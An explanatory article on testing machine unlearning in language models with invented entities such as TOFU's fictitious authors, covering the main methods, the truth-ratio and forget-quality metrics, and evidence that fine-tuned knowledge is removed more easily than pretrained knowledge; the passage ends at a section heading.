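# Testing unlearning on invented entities added by fine-tuning, and how that knowledge differs from pretraining knowledge

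## What unlearning is, and why it is tested on invented entities

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses a chosen part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, that part may be a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods. A common way to test one is to invent some people, train a model on facts about them, and then try to remove those facts with the method.

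### From training to removal

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set most of the weights during pretraining, when they run the model over trillions of tokens of text, largely from the web, and repeatedly adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training from the pretrained weights, but it is shorter and uses a much smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, for instance, or to add new facts.

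Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying, roughly, that it gives correct answers about the fact a high probability. Pretrained knowledge comes from the main training run, and fine-tuned knowledge comes from a short training phase afterwards.

Suppose a woman asks the company that runs a model to remove everything the model has learned about her, citing the "right to be forgotten" in European Union privacy law. She is not famous, and one Wikipedia article mentions her. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Anchors to Supervision* that a realistic request would contain only her name, perhaps with a short description to distinguish her from others who share it. The company would have to work out what information to remove.

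In principle, the company could comply by removing every document about her from the corpus and pretraining the model again. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, judge success by this standard, so an unlearned model should behave like one that never had the unwanted examples in its training data. But no company will repeat pretraining for one request. The company could instead leave the weights alone and add a filter to catch questions about her, but the knowledge would still be in the weights, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, doubt that filters remain practical as requests accumulate. Most unlearning research therefore trains the finished model a little further in a way meant to undo what it learned about her. The retrained model remains an ideal to compare against.

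### The list nobody can write

Unlearning involves three sets of examples, usually written as questions with answers. The target set is everything the model knows about the woman. The forget set is the material the company gives the unlearning method to remove. The retain set holds examples of knowledge the model should keep.

If the request concerned one known passage of text, the target set and the forget set could be the same. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the two differ for a whole person, because nobody can write down the target set in advance.

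The company could, for example, search the corpus for her name, though outside researchers usually can't because they have no access to the training data. But the search would return documents, while the target set is what the model retained from them. The model may have kept nothing from one page and a lot from another. Some pages may describe her without naming her, and a model can sometimes put together an answer that no single page contained.

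The company could ask her for the list instead, but she can't know what is in the model, and she would have to send in the very details she wants gone. Li and colleagues add that the company would find it hard to check a list submitted by someone outside, and that a malicious list might include somebody else's data.

The remaining option is to ask the model itself, which Ma and colleagues tried. They prompted a model to write questions about a person, took its most likely answers, and then had it judge each pair five times, keeping only the pairs it confirmed every time. They ran the procedure on invented people, for whom they had the true list of 20 question-answer pairs, and scored how much of that list the generated pairs covered. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match for every true pair. Twenty generated pairs scored about 0.31, and forty scored about 0.41. Generating forty pairs took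 36 rounds of prompting on average, compared with 6 or 7 for twenty.

This shortfall also makes the removal less complete. Ma and colleagues applied one of the stronger methods (NPO, explained below) to a model that gave the true answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.99. That probability fell to 0.03 when the forget set was the true list, but only to 0.51 when it was twenty self-generated pairs. So a method can do well on the examples it receives and still leave much of the model's knowledge of the person in place. Ma and colleagues could calculate these figures only because they had invented the people. For the woman in the example, there is no true list to score against.

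The retain set raises a milder version of the same difficulty. It should contain facts closely related to her, such as facts about her town or profession, because unlearning would probably do the most collateral damage there. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), who introduced *TOFU*, a benchmark built on fictitious authors, expect that finding a suitable retain set will be a challenge in real cases.

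### The methods

Six methods appear often in this literature. In what follows, $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, $w$ is the current weights and $w_0$ is the weights before unlearning. The probability the model assigns to answer $a$ given question $q$ is $p_w(a \mid q)$. The ordinary training loss on a pair is $-\log p_w(a \mid q)$, often divided by the length of the answer, and $L(F)$ and $L(R)$ are its averages over the two sets. Normal training lowers this loss, while each method below minimises a different quantity.

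- Gradient ascent minimises $-L(F)$. This is ordinary training run backwards: it makes the correct answers in the forget set less and less likely.
- Gradient difference minimises $-L(F) + L(R)$, so it adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.
- KL minimisation minimises $-L(F) + K(R)$. Here $K(R)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.
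- Preference optimisation towards refusals trains the model to answer the forget-set questions with "I don't know" or something similar. In the version that Maini and colleagues use, it minimises $L(F_{\text{idk}}) + L(R)$, where $F_{\text{idk}}$ has the old questions with refusals as answers.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises the average over the forget set of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$, where $r = p_w(a \mid q)/p_{w_0}(a \mid q)$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Researchers usually add $L(R)$.
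- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the model. It minimises $\lVert h_w(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_w(x_R) - h_{w_0}(x_R) \rVert^2$, averaged over forget texts $x_F$ and retain texts $x_R$. Here $h$ stands for the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) at one layer, $u$ is a random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants.

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, and its push against an answer does not weaken once the model has stopped giving that answer. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent, used alone, soon makes the model produce gibberish, and they designed NPO to fix this. NPO's gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods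 begin identically. The factor shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability gets a push about 18% as strong as gradient ascent would give it. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

In papers on the refusal method, "preference optimisation" can refer to different losses. Maini and colleagues found the original form of direct preference optimisation (DPO) unstable and replaced it with the plain loss in the list. Ma and colleagues use DPO, which raises the probability of the refusal relative to the old answer, with both measured against the original model. Refusing is also a weak kind of forgetting. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the model's replies to questions about the removed person shared almost no words with the old answers, yet the model still gave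 those answers a length-adjusted probability of about 0.35.

RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which concerns hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The first term of its loss pushes the model's activations on the forget texts towards a meaningless point, so that later layers receive little usable information. The second term keeps the activations on the retain texts near their original values.

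All six methods assume the company already has a forget set, and all except plain gradient ascent and bare NPO also need a retain set. None of them helps the company find out what information about the woman the model contains. After running one, the company cannot easily tell how well it worked, because it has neither a complete list of questions to test the model with nor a retrained model for comparison.

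### Why invent the entity

Some benchmarks test knowledge already in the model despite these limits. Dorna and colleagues list three well-known examples: WMDP, RWKU (which targets famous people) and a task that removes knowledge of Harry Potter. They list five others that first add the knowledge by fine-tuning. The added knowledge need not be fictional, and one of the five, MUSE, uses news articles and books. But TOFU, among the most cited unlearning benchmarks, uses 200 invented authors. An injected entity is an invented person, place or thing that testers teach to a model this way. Ma and colleagues call it a pseudo-entity.

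Invented entities are useful mainly because they are absent from the model's earlier training data. A language model wrote the TOFU biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace and genre, and no earlier corpus contains them. Maini and colleagues can therefore identify the exact and only source of the model's knowledge about each author, and control how much exposure the model gets. With a real person, a correct answer after unlearning might come from an overlooked interview, a copied web page or a lucky inference, and a tester would struggle to tell which.

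The target set is therefore complete. Everything the model knows about an author came from that author's 20 question-answer pairs, so testers can question the model on all of it. They can also give the unlearning method all of the pairs or only some of them and compare the results, as Ma and colleagues did.

Using invented entities also reduces the computation needed to test unlearning. The ideal comparison is with a model that was never trained on the target set, called a reference model or retain model. For a real person, producing one would require finding every document about that person and repeating pretraining without them. For an invented entity, testers can return to the pretrained model, which was trained before the entity was introduced, and repeat only the fine-tuning without the entities they want to remove. In TOFU, where the entities are invented authors, the full fine-tuning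 data consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, and Maini and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors. Dorna and colleagues have since released a version with a one-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and put the turnaround for an experiment at 15 minutes, which makes repeated experiments practical for a university group.

Finally, testing on invented entities puts nobody's privacy at stake. A public benchmark has to publish the facts to be removed, which for the woman who wrote the letter would spread the details she wanted gone. Benchmarks on real people can avoid this problem by choosing celebrities, as RWKU does, but Maini and colleagues regard celebrities as the less pressing case. Celebrities' lives are already public, and it is not clear what it would mean for a model to forget a former president who appears throughout its training data. Maini and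 colleagues expect real requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents.

They designed TOFU with such a person in mind, and describe it as a controlled stand-in for the private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Applying the results of any such test to real people assumes that removing an injected entity resembles removing a real one. If it does, a method should damage the rest of the model about as much when it erases the woman as when it erases an invented author, and the method that works best on the invented authors should also work best on her. But the model learned her facts during pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, and learned the invented authors' facts later, in a few passes over a small file of questions and answers. In the same paper, Ma and colleagues tested whether this difference matters and report that the fine-tuned entities were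 more fragile. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, makes the same comparison using 139 real concepts and a set of synthetic ones.

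## How an invented entity is added to a model and its removal scored

For each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, Maini and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a birthplace, a gender, a year of birth, a genre, the parents' occupations and some book titles to imitate. They asked it to make up a name and an award, then write 20 questions with answers. The prompt required detailed, self-contained answers and the author's full name in every question, so each pair makes sense on its own.

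An earlier trial with 50 authors and no lists had produced biographies that were too similar. GPT-4 put most of the births between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975 and in August. It gave most of the authors a university education and a "magical" style, and it overused the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" in their book titles. Another language model could guess such details without having read about the author, since it probably picked up similar biases from its own pretraining. The authors were invented so that a model's knowledge of them would come only from fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues therefore chose the attributes themselves and took words for the titles from real books in each genre, two books at a time. They checked the new biographies by eye and found them much more varied.

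### Teaching the authors to a model

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on the biographies. They used each question as the prompt and computed the training loss only on the answer's tokens. Each model trained on each of the 4,000 question-answer pairs only five times, always in the same words. Each weight update used 32 pairs, for a total of 625 updates.

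The benchmark has three sizes of forget set, covering 1% of the data (2 authors, 40 pairs), 5% (10 authors, 200 pairs) and 10% (20 authors, 400 pairs). All the pairs about the remaining authors form the retain set.

Maini and colleagues also trained a reference model for each forget-set size, using only the 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 pairs in the retain set. These pairs include thousands of answers about other authors, so the reference model still learns the style of TOFU answers, which affects several of the scores below.

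### Why the score before injection is not zero

To check that the fine-tuning worked, testers ask the model the TOFU questions and compare its answers with the true ones using ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the true answer. Ma and colleagues report that the average for Llama2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3794 before fine-tuning to 0.9779 after. Maini and colleagues got a similar rise with their Llama model, from 0.3640 to 0.9849, and a smaller one with Phi-1.5, from 0.4399 to 0.8693.

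A model that was never trained on these people can still score 0.38 because most of the words in a TOFU answer are not the fact being tested. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the true answer is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If the model wrongly replies "Carmen Montenegro writes romance novels", it scores 0.3 because the reply shares "Carmen", "Montenegro" and "writes" with the true answer. If it had also learned the usual wording of TOFU answers, it might reply "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of romance", which is just as wrong but scores 0.8.

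Zero is therefore the wrong target for an unlearning method. A model that had forgotten an author should still score around 0.38, and probably higher if it kept the style it learned from the other authors. Ma and colleagues applied five methods to the chat model, with all 20 pairs as the forget set, and all five brought ROUGE below the level of the model never trained on the author. Gradient difference came closest to that level, at 0.37, while KL minimisation fell to 0.11 and refusal training to 0.01. The low scores show that the model now behaves differently from one never trained on the author, not that it has forgotten more thoroughly.

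### The truth ratio

Word overlap also depends only on the answer the model produces. A model might stop producing the true answer but still assign it a much higher probability than any false one. Maini and colleagues therefore designed a second measure, the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers.

For each question they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the true answer, $\tilde a$, and five false answers, $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$, with the same general wording but a different fact. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers puts Romance in place of Historical Fiction. With $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, the truth ratio is

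$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_w(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{p_w(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for length, since a long answer would otherwise look improbable just for having more tokens. The true answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact words in the training file, perhaps by more than it raises the probability of the fact. Ma and colleagues found evidence of this. Their fine-tuned chat model gave the original answers probabilities near 1, but it ranked the paraphrased true answer above all five false ones for only 65.5% of the questions, where chance would give about 17%.

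The formula above, from the TOFU paper, uses an ordinary average in the numerator. The published code uses a geometric mean instead (the fifth root of the product of the five probabilities). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* that TOFU's creators confirmed to them that the geometric mean is correct. The difference is usually small. If the five false answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.20 and the geometric mean is about 0.19.

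Here is a made-up example for one question, using the ordinary average:

| Model | Paraphrased true answer | Average of five false answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all 200 authors | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| After unlearning with method A | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| After unlearning with method B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.00 |

The fully fine-tuned model gives the true answer three times the probability of a typical false one, so its ratio is low. The reference model has learned nothing that would make one genre more likely than another, so its ratio is 1. Method A cut the probability of the true answer by 90%, but it cut the probabilities of the false answers by the same proportion. The true answer is still three times as likely as a typical false one, so the ratio has not changed. Method B went too far and made the true answer less likely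 than the false ones. Someone who could read the probabilities might identify the true answer by its unusually low probability.

On the forget set, a higher truth ratio means more forgetting, at least until the ratio reaches the level of the reference model. Maini and colleagues state this direction in their results. Ma and colleagues use the same fraction but say that a smaller value indicates more forgetting. They also report whichever is smaller, $R$ or $1/R$, to keep the number between 0 and 1. Under that rule, the model in the table that knows the answer (0.33) and the one that method B pushed too far (3.00) would both score 0.33, while the TOFU definition gives them different scores.

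### Forget quality

A truth ratio describes one question, so to score a whole forget set, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. They then test whether the two sets of ratios could have come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value of that test.

The test is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any threshold, one can work out what share of each model's ratios falls at or below it. The test statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares at any threshold. When both collections contain $n$ numbers, the formula in the TOFU paper reduces to

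$$p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with a maximum of 1. A small p-value means that a gap as large as $D$ would rarely arise by chance if the two models' ratios had the same distribution. A large one means the test has found no clear difference.

The smallest forget set has 40 questions. Suppose that 30 of the fully fine-tuned model's ratios are at or below 0.7, compared with 10 of the reference model's, and that the gap is widest there. Then $D = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and $p = 2e^{-10}$, or about 0.00009, so the test easily distinguishes the two models. Now suppose that after unlearning only 16 of the 40 ratios are at or below 0.7, and that the gap is still widest there. Then $D = 0.15$ and $p = 2e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.81, which Maini and colleagues would call strong forgetting.

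The same gap of 0.15 on the largest forget set, with 400 questions, gives $p = 2e^{-9}$, or about 0.0002. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the method now fails, although the unlearned model is exactly as far from the reference model as before. The p-value reflects how confident one can be that some difference exists, and this confidence grows with the number of questions. The effect appears in the figures Maini and colleagues give for a Llama model that has undergone no unlearning. Its forget quality is about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the 1% set, $5 \times 10^{-15}$ on the 5% set and $10^{-19}$ on the 10% set. Forget qualities are therefore comparable only between forget sets of the same size.

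With very few questions, the test may fail to detect that a model still has all the knowledge it was meant to lose. Ma and colleagues remove one author at a time, which leaves only 20 questions per test, so $D$ must exceed about 0.43 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Before any unlearning, the average forget quality over their 20 chosen authors was 0.0300 for the chat model and 0.0655 for Phi-1.5. The Phi-1.5 average is above the 0.05 threshold, so the model would pass on average as having forgotten these authors, even though it gave the answers about them a probability of 0.93.

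Maini and colleagues also checked the measure itself. Reference models for different splits should look alike on authors that none of them has seen, and they did, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. The original pretrained Llama, which had seen none of the authors, should also pass. Its p-values were 0.165 for the smallest split, 0.0297 for the middle one and 0.0031 for the largest. Maini and colleagues count this as a pass, but two of the three values are below 0.05, probably because the reference model has learned how TOFU answers are worded and the pretrained model has not. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles one that studied the other authors, which is narrower than whether it is ignorant of the forgotten ones.

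A badly damaged model can pass too. If unlearning leaves a model producing only gibberish, it may give true and false answers the same tiny probability, and Maini and colleagues warn that its truth ratios can then match those of the reference model. They had also expected a model with random weights to pass, but it failed on all three splits. On the larger forget sets, however, the unlearned models that reached a high forget quality were also the ones that had become unusable.

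Forget quality is also limited because it depends only on the probabilities the system outputs, so a system can score almost perfectly without removing any knowledge from the model's weights. Liu and colleagues' method, for example, leaves the weights unchanged. A separate classifier identifies questions about authors in the forget set, and the software distorts the numbers that encode those questions before they reach the model. One version of this method had a forget quality close to 1 on all three splits with both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5, with no loss elsewhere, although the model still contained everything it had learned about the authors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the weights could get round the classifier.

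### Model utility

Because a ruined model can have a good forget quality, Maini and colleagues always report a second number, model utility. It covers three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forgotten authors: the retain set, a set about real authors, and a set of general facts about the world. On each set they take three measurements:

- the probability of the correct answer, which for the real authors and world facts is its share among several options
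- the ROUGE score
- the truth ratio, turned round to $\max(0, 1 - R)$ so that a higher value means better knowledge

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It drops sharply if any one result is close to zero. If eight of the results are 0.6 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.54, which looks tolerable, but the harmonic mean is 0.27.

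Three of the nine measurements cover other invented authors, also added in fine-tuning, and the other six cover things the model learned in pretraining, so a single utility figure mixes damage to both kinds of knowledge. Ma and colleagues use the same name for a figure that replaces the retain set with general trivia questions the model could already answer, and the truth ratio with the accuracy measure described above. All nine of their measurements cover pretrained knowledge, so a method could badly damage the model's knowledge of the remaining invented authors without changing this figure much. They report results for those authors separately.

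Maini and colleagues scored four methods on both utility and forget quality: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and refusal training. They kept computation proportional to the size of the forget set, so a method that used the retain set could process no more retain examples than forget examples in each pass. None of the four did well. On the 1% set, utility stayed steady but forget quality never reached 0.05, and doubling the training from five passes to ten did not change this for Phi-1.5. On the 5% set, several of the final models had high forget quality but much lower utility. Some began to produce gibberish after two passes. After KL minimisation, for instance, Llama's answer to a question about one author's future plans ended in "running running running".

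Unlearning the 5% set with gradient difference lowered ROUGE steeply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts. Maini and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since real authors are more like invented authors than geography facts are. But the model also learned about the invented authors in fine-tuning, unlike the real authors and world facts. The TOFU results alone don't show how much of the steep fall comes from similar subject matter and how much from learning in fine-tuning.

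### What a known target set makes measurable

TOFU gives the unlearning method every pair about the authors it should remove. Its creators say openly that this leaves out half of the real problem, which is finding out what to remove. Ma and colleagues used the same invented authors to study the missing half. For each of 20 authors they ran five methods twice, once with the 20 true pairs as the forget set and once with 20 pairs that they had elicited from the model itself. In both cases they scored the result on the 20 true pairs. These are the results for the chat model:

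| Method | Forget quality, true pairs | Forget quality, elicited pairs | Utility, true pairs | Utility, elicited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.6349 | 0.6349 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1740 | 0.1012 | 0.5694 | 0.5282 |
| Gradient difference | 0.3604 | 0.1177 | 0.6795 | 0.5515 |
| KL minimisation | 0.2430 | 0.1007 | 0.5549 | 0.5321 |
| Refusal training | 0.2981 | 0.2765 | 0.7213 | 0.7306 |
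| NPO with a retain loss | 0.5253 | 0.0875 | 0.6111 | 0.5258 |

NPO with a retain loss is the best of the five methods when it has the true pairs and the worst when it has the elicited ones. Its score also drops on Phi-1.5, from 0.5104 to 0.0794. Ma and colleagues suggest that current methods concentrate on the forget set and don't affect the rest of what the model knows about the person. NPO would be especially prone to this, since its updates weaken once the listed answers have become unlikely, whether or not the unlisted ones have also become less likely. A ranking of methods on perfect forget sets is a poor guide to which one would work best for a company that has to draw up its own list.

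Refusal training is the exception, scoring almost the same with either set. A model that learns to decline a few questions about someone may well decline the others too, and may also decline questions about other people. With the true pairs, refusal training lowered ROUGE on the authors it was not meant to affect from 0.98 to 0.08.

To find out why the elicited pairs did so much worse, Ma and colleagues turned to their score for how much of the true list a set of pairs covers, which they call knowledge coverage. It relies on BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. Each elicited pair is matched to the true pair it most resembles:

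$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} M(t)$$

Here $T$ is the set of true pairs, and $M(t)$ is the highest BERTScore among the elicited pairs whose closest match is $t$, or 0 if there are none. Suppose the 20 elicited pairs have only 7 of the 20 true pairs as their closest matches, and the best similarity for each of the 7 is 0.9. Coverage is then $7 \times 0.9 / 20$, or about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that Ma and colleagues found. Even this may be too high, because two sentences that name different genres for the same author are still very similar as texts.

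They then swapped some of the elicited pairs for true ones while keeping the total at 20. Replacing a quarter, a half and three quarters of them raised coverage to 0.45, 0.60 and 0.79. Forget quality improved as coverage rose for most of the methods, and utility stayed about the same. Since the number of pairs was constant, these gains must come from what the list contained. When they instead added more elicited pairs, forget quality also improved, but utility fell for every method except refusal training, probably because a longer list meant more updates to the weights.

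The results in the table are somewhat optimistic, because they too depend on a known target set. Ma and colleagues report each method at the first peak of its forget quality. A tester needs the true questions and a reference model to find that peak, so a company handling a real removal request would have to decide when to stop unlearning in some other way.

### Faces and personal data

Other researchers have kept the basic plan and changed what the model learns. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) gave TOFU's invented authors faces, to test models that take pictures as well as text. They generated 2,000 artificial portraits, estimated the age, gender and ethnicity of each with an image model, and picked a suitable one for every invented author. These authors were older on average than the portraits, so the researchers aged some of the faces with editing software. They then used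 another image generator to place each face in scenes based on the author's question-answer pairs, making eight pictures per scene. They used fake-image detectors to choose the most realistic of the eight and GPT-4o to caption it.

The resulting dataset has 3,770 captioned pictures and 4,000 text pairs. Some pictures are missing because of the generating models' safety restrictions, and others because of mistakes in TOFU, such as an author with no name. To check realism, Dontsov and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between collections of images. The generated faces were 74.4 and 69.2 away from two collections of real faces, which were 62.1 apart.

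They fine-tuned a model on both the pictures and the text, and trained a reference model without the forget set. They also redefined forget quality, replacing the p-value with 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the truth ratios of the tested model and the reference model. This avoids the p-value's dependence on the number of questions, because it estimates the size of the gap rather than the confidence that one exists. But in their main comparison, the model already scored 0.85 out of 1 before unlearning, and none of the eleven methods scored higher. The new score identifies some badly damaged models but does little to distinguish a model that has forgotten from one that has not. Their simpler average of the three measurements on the forget set is more informative. It fell from 0.35 before unlearning to 0.22 after a form of refusal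 training, compared with 0.19 for the reference model.

CLEAR is still used. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) tests a new method on it by showing the model a picture and asking for the person's name. The paper also uses MLLMU, a benchmark with 500 fictional characters and 153 public figures, which additionally tests whether the model still recognises a forgotten character in a different image.

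The details in TOFU are mostly harmless, such as genres, prizes and fathers' occupations. A person who asks a company to remove her data is more likely to be worried about her address. *LUME*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, therefore uses 405 biographies containing invented personal data. Each person has a random name, date of birth and phone number, along with an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number. The Social Security numbers start with 900, which no real one does, and each home address combines a street from one state with a city and postcode from another. The language model Mixtral 8x7B turned each person's details into a short biography.

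LUME uses five fixed questions about each person and counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, ignoring capitalization. For most fields this removes the problem of the high starting score, because a model can't guess a nine-digit number from knowing how such sentences usually go. The email addresses are an exception because they all consist of the first name, an underscore, the last name and the same domain. A model that had learned this pattern from the people it was supposed to remember could work out the address of anyone whose name it saw, so even a perfectly unlearned model might answer one question in five correctly.

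Ramakrishna and colleagues also test whether the model can complete a biography from its first half, and they add a second task with 393 invented short stories. They argue that TOFU's facts are too easy to separate from everything else. Removing a few answers about an author is unlikely to damage anything broader, such as the model's grammar, while removing a whole story might. The four methods they tried did poorly on all the tasks. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation drove scores to zero on both the forget set and the retain set, though gradient difference later recovered some of the retained material. NPO did better, but its scores were also falling towards zero.

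LUME's third task uses 589 biographies of real people, taken from Wikipedia pages in the pretraining data of OLMo, the openly documented model that Ramakrishna and colleagues chose for their tests. They fine-tuned OLMo on these biographies and the invented material until it could recite all of it. The task therefore doesn't directly test the removal of pretrained knowledge, because the model learned about these people in pretraining and then learned their biographies again, word for word, just before the test.

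## Direct comparisons of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

Several research groups have run the same unlearning methods on fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge to check whether both respond in the same way. It is hard to keep everything else equal in these comparisons. Ideally, the model would know the real and invented entities equally well before unlearning, the questions about them would be similar, and the weight updates would be equally strong, but the experiments so far fall short of this in various ways. Some experiments measure how much the model forgets about the target, while others measure what else it loses.

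### Damage to other people

To study the effect of longer unlearning, Ma and colleagues removed TOFU authors one at a time from their chat model and scored it after every five weight updates, up to 25. Under all five unlearning methods, scores for the other invented authors fell further than scores for trivia, real authors and world facts, which the model had learned in pretraining.

Their main experiment shows how large the difference can be. These are ROUGE scores for knowledge the model was supposed to keep, with all 20 true pairs as the forget set:

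| Method | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gradient difference | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| KL minimisation | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Refusal training caused the steepest fall, but the model had mostly learned to decline questions about invented authors and kept most of what it knew about them. It still gave the original answers a length-adjusted probability of 0.72, down from 0.99, and ranked the paraphrased true answer above all the false ones for 59% of the questions, down from 63%. KL minimisation damaged this knowledge more, lowering the probability to 0.46 and the share of questions ranked correctly to 53%.

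As in the original TOFU experiments, these falls might occur because the invented authors are similar to one another, and might have little to do with fine-tuning. Also, the retain set consisted of trivia questions, so four of the five methods kept training the model on trivia, and none trained it on the other authors.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that included real people, using Llama2-7B-Base, the version without chat training. To test fine-tuned knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on the TOFU authors and picked 20 to remove. To test pretrained knowledge, they had ChatGPT write question-answer pairs about celebrities from Wikipedia and kept only those the model already answered correctly, which left 20 celebrities with 20 pairs each. They removed one person at a time with each of the five methods, used all 20 pairs as the forget set, and averaged the results over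 the 20 people. They scored each group of questions by the harmonic mean of probability, ROUGE and accuracy.

When Ma and colleagues removed a celebrity the model knew from pretraining, scores for other celebrities followed the same trend as scores for the rest of the model's knowledge with all five methods. When they removed an invented author added by fine-tuning, three of the methods (gradient difference, KL minimisation and refusal training) damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than the rest of the model's knowledge. They conclude that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile than pretrained knowledge.

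The celebrities are a useful but imperfect control. If unlearning simply spread to people similar to the target, it should also have damaged the model's knowledge of the other celebrities, but celebrities differ from one another much more than TOFU authors do. The model also learned all the invented authors together in one short run, so undoing what it learned about one of them may undo some of what it learned about the others. That would be a real difference from pretraining, but a narrower one than fine-tuned knowledge being fragile in general. Removing a celebrity from a model that has also learned the TOFU authors could help separate these two explanations. If fine-tuned knowledge is fragile in general, removing the celebrity should still damage knowledge of the invented authors most.

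The experiment is evidence about collateral damage and does not establish how fast the model forgets the target. An invented author could take as many updates to erase as a celebrity, even if erasing the invented author did more damage to the model's knowledge of the other invented authors. If the result holds up, benchmarks such as TOFU overstate the collateral damage from a real unlearning request. Removing the woman in the earlier example would then do less harm to the model's knowledge of similar people than removing an invented author does.

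### How fast the model forgets

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* measures speed directly, in models that take both images and text. Its benchmark, GEMMU, includes two matched comparisons. One compares real people with 40 of the invented identities from CLEAR, and the other compares real landmarks with 40 fictitious ones, such as the Opal Tower in Sydney and the Scarlet Whispers Abbey, supposedly completed in the 11th century. The questions about real and fictitious landmarks cover the same kinds of facts, such as location or completion date.

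GEMMU taught the invented concepts to two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, and adjusts only those two. GEMMU used a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

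They then ran NPO, also with LoRA, on the real and invented concepts with identical settings. After each epoch (one pass through the training examples), they asked the questions with the images and divided the score by the score before unlearning. In both models, the score for the invented concepts fell sharply within the first epoch, while the score for the real ones fell much more slowly.

The choice of settings is unlikely to explain this. GEMMU chose each method's settings by how well they worked on real concepts and reused them for the invented ones, so any advantage from tuning should have gone to the real concepts. The choice of method probably does matter, because NPO came last of the nine methods tested on real concepts. Averaged over eight methods, leaving out one that prunes parts of the network instead of training it, the curves still show the model forgetting the invented concepts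 faster, but with a smaller gap. GEMMU attributes the smaller gap to methods that barely removed anything and methods that wrecked the model, since both leave the two kinds of knowledge with similar scores.

A forgetting curve also covers only the forget set, so it can't distinguish a model that has forgotten the target from one that broke down completely in the first epoch. To show that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove, researchers need to know what else the model had lost by the time it forgot the target. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* approaches that question with a mathematical argument rather than a second set of curves.

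### The cost to general ability

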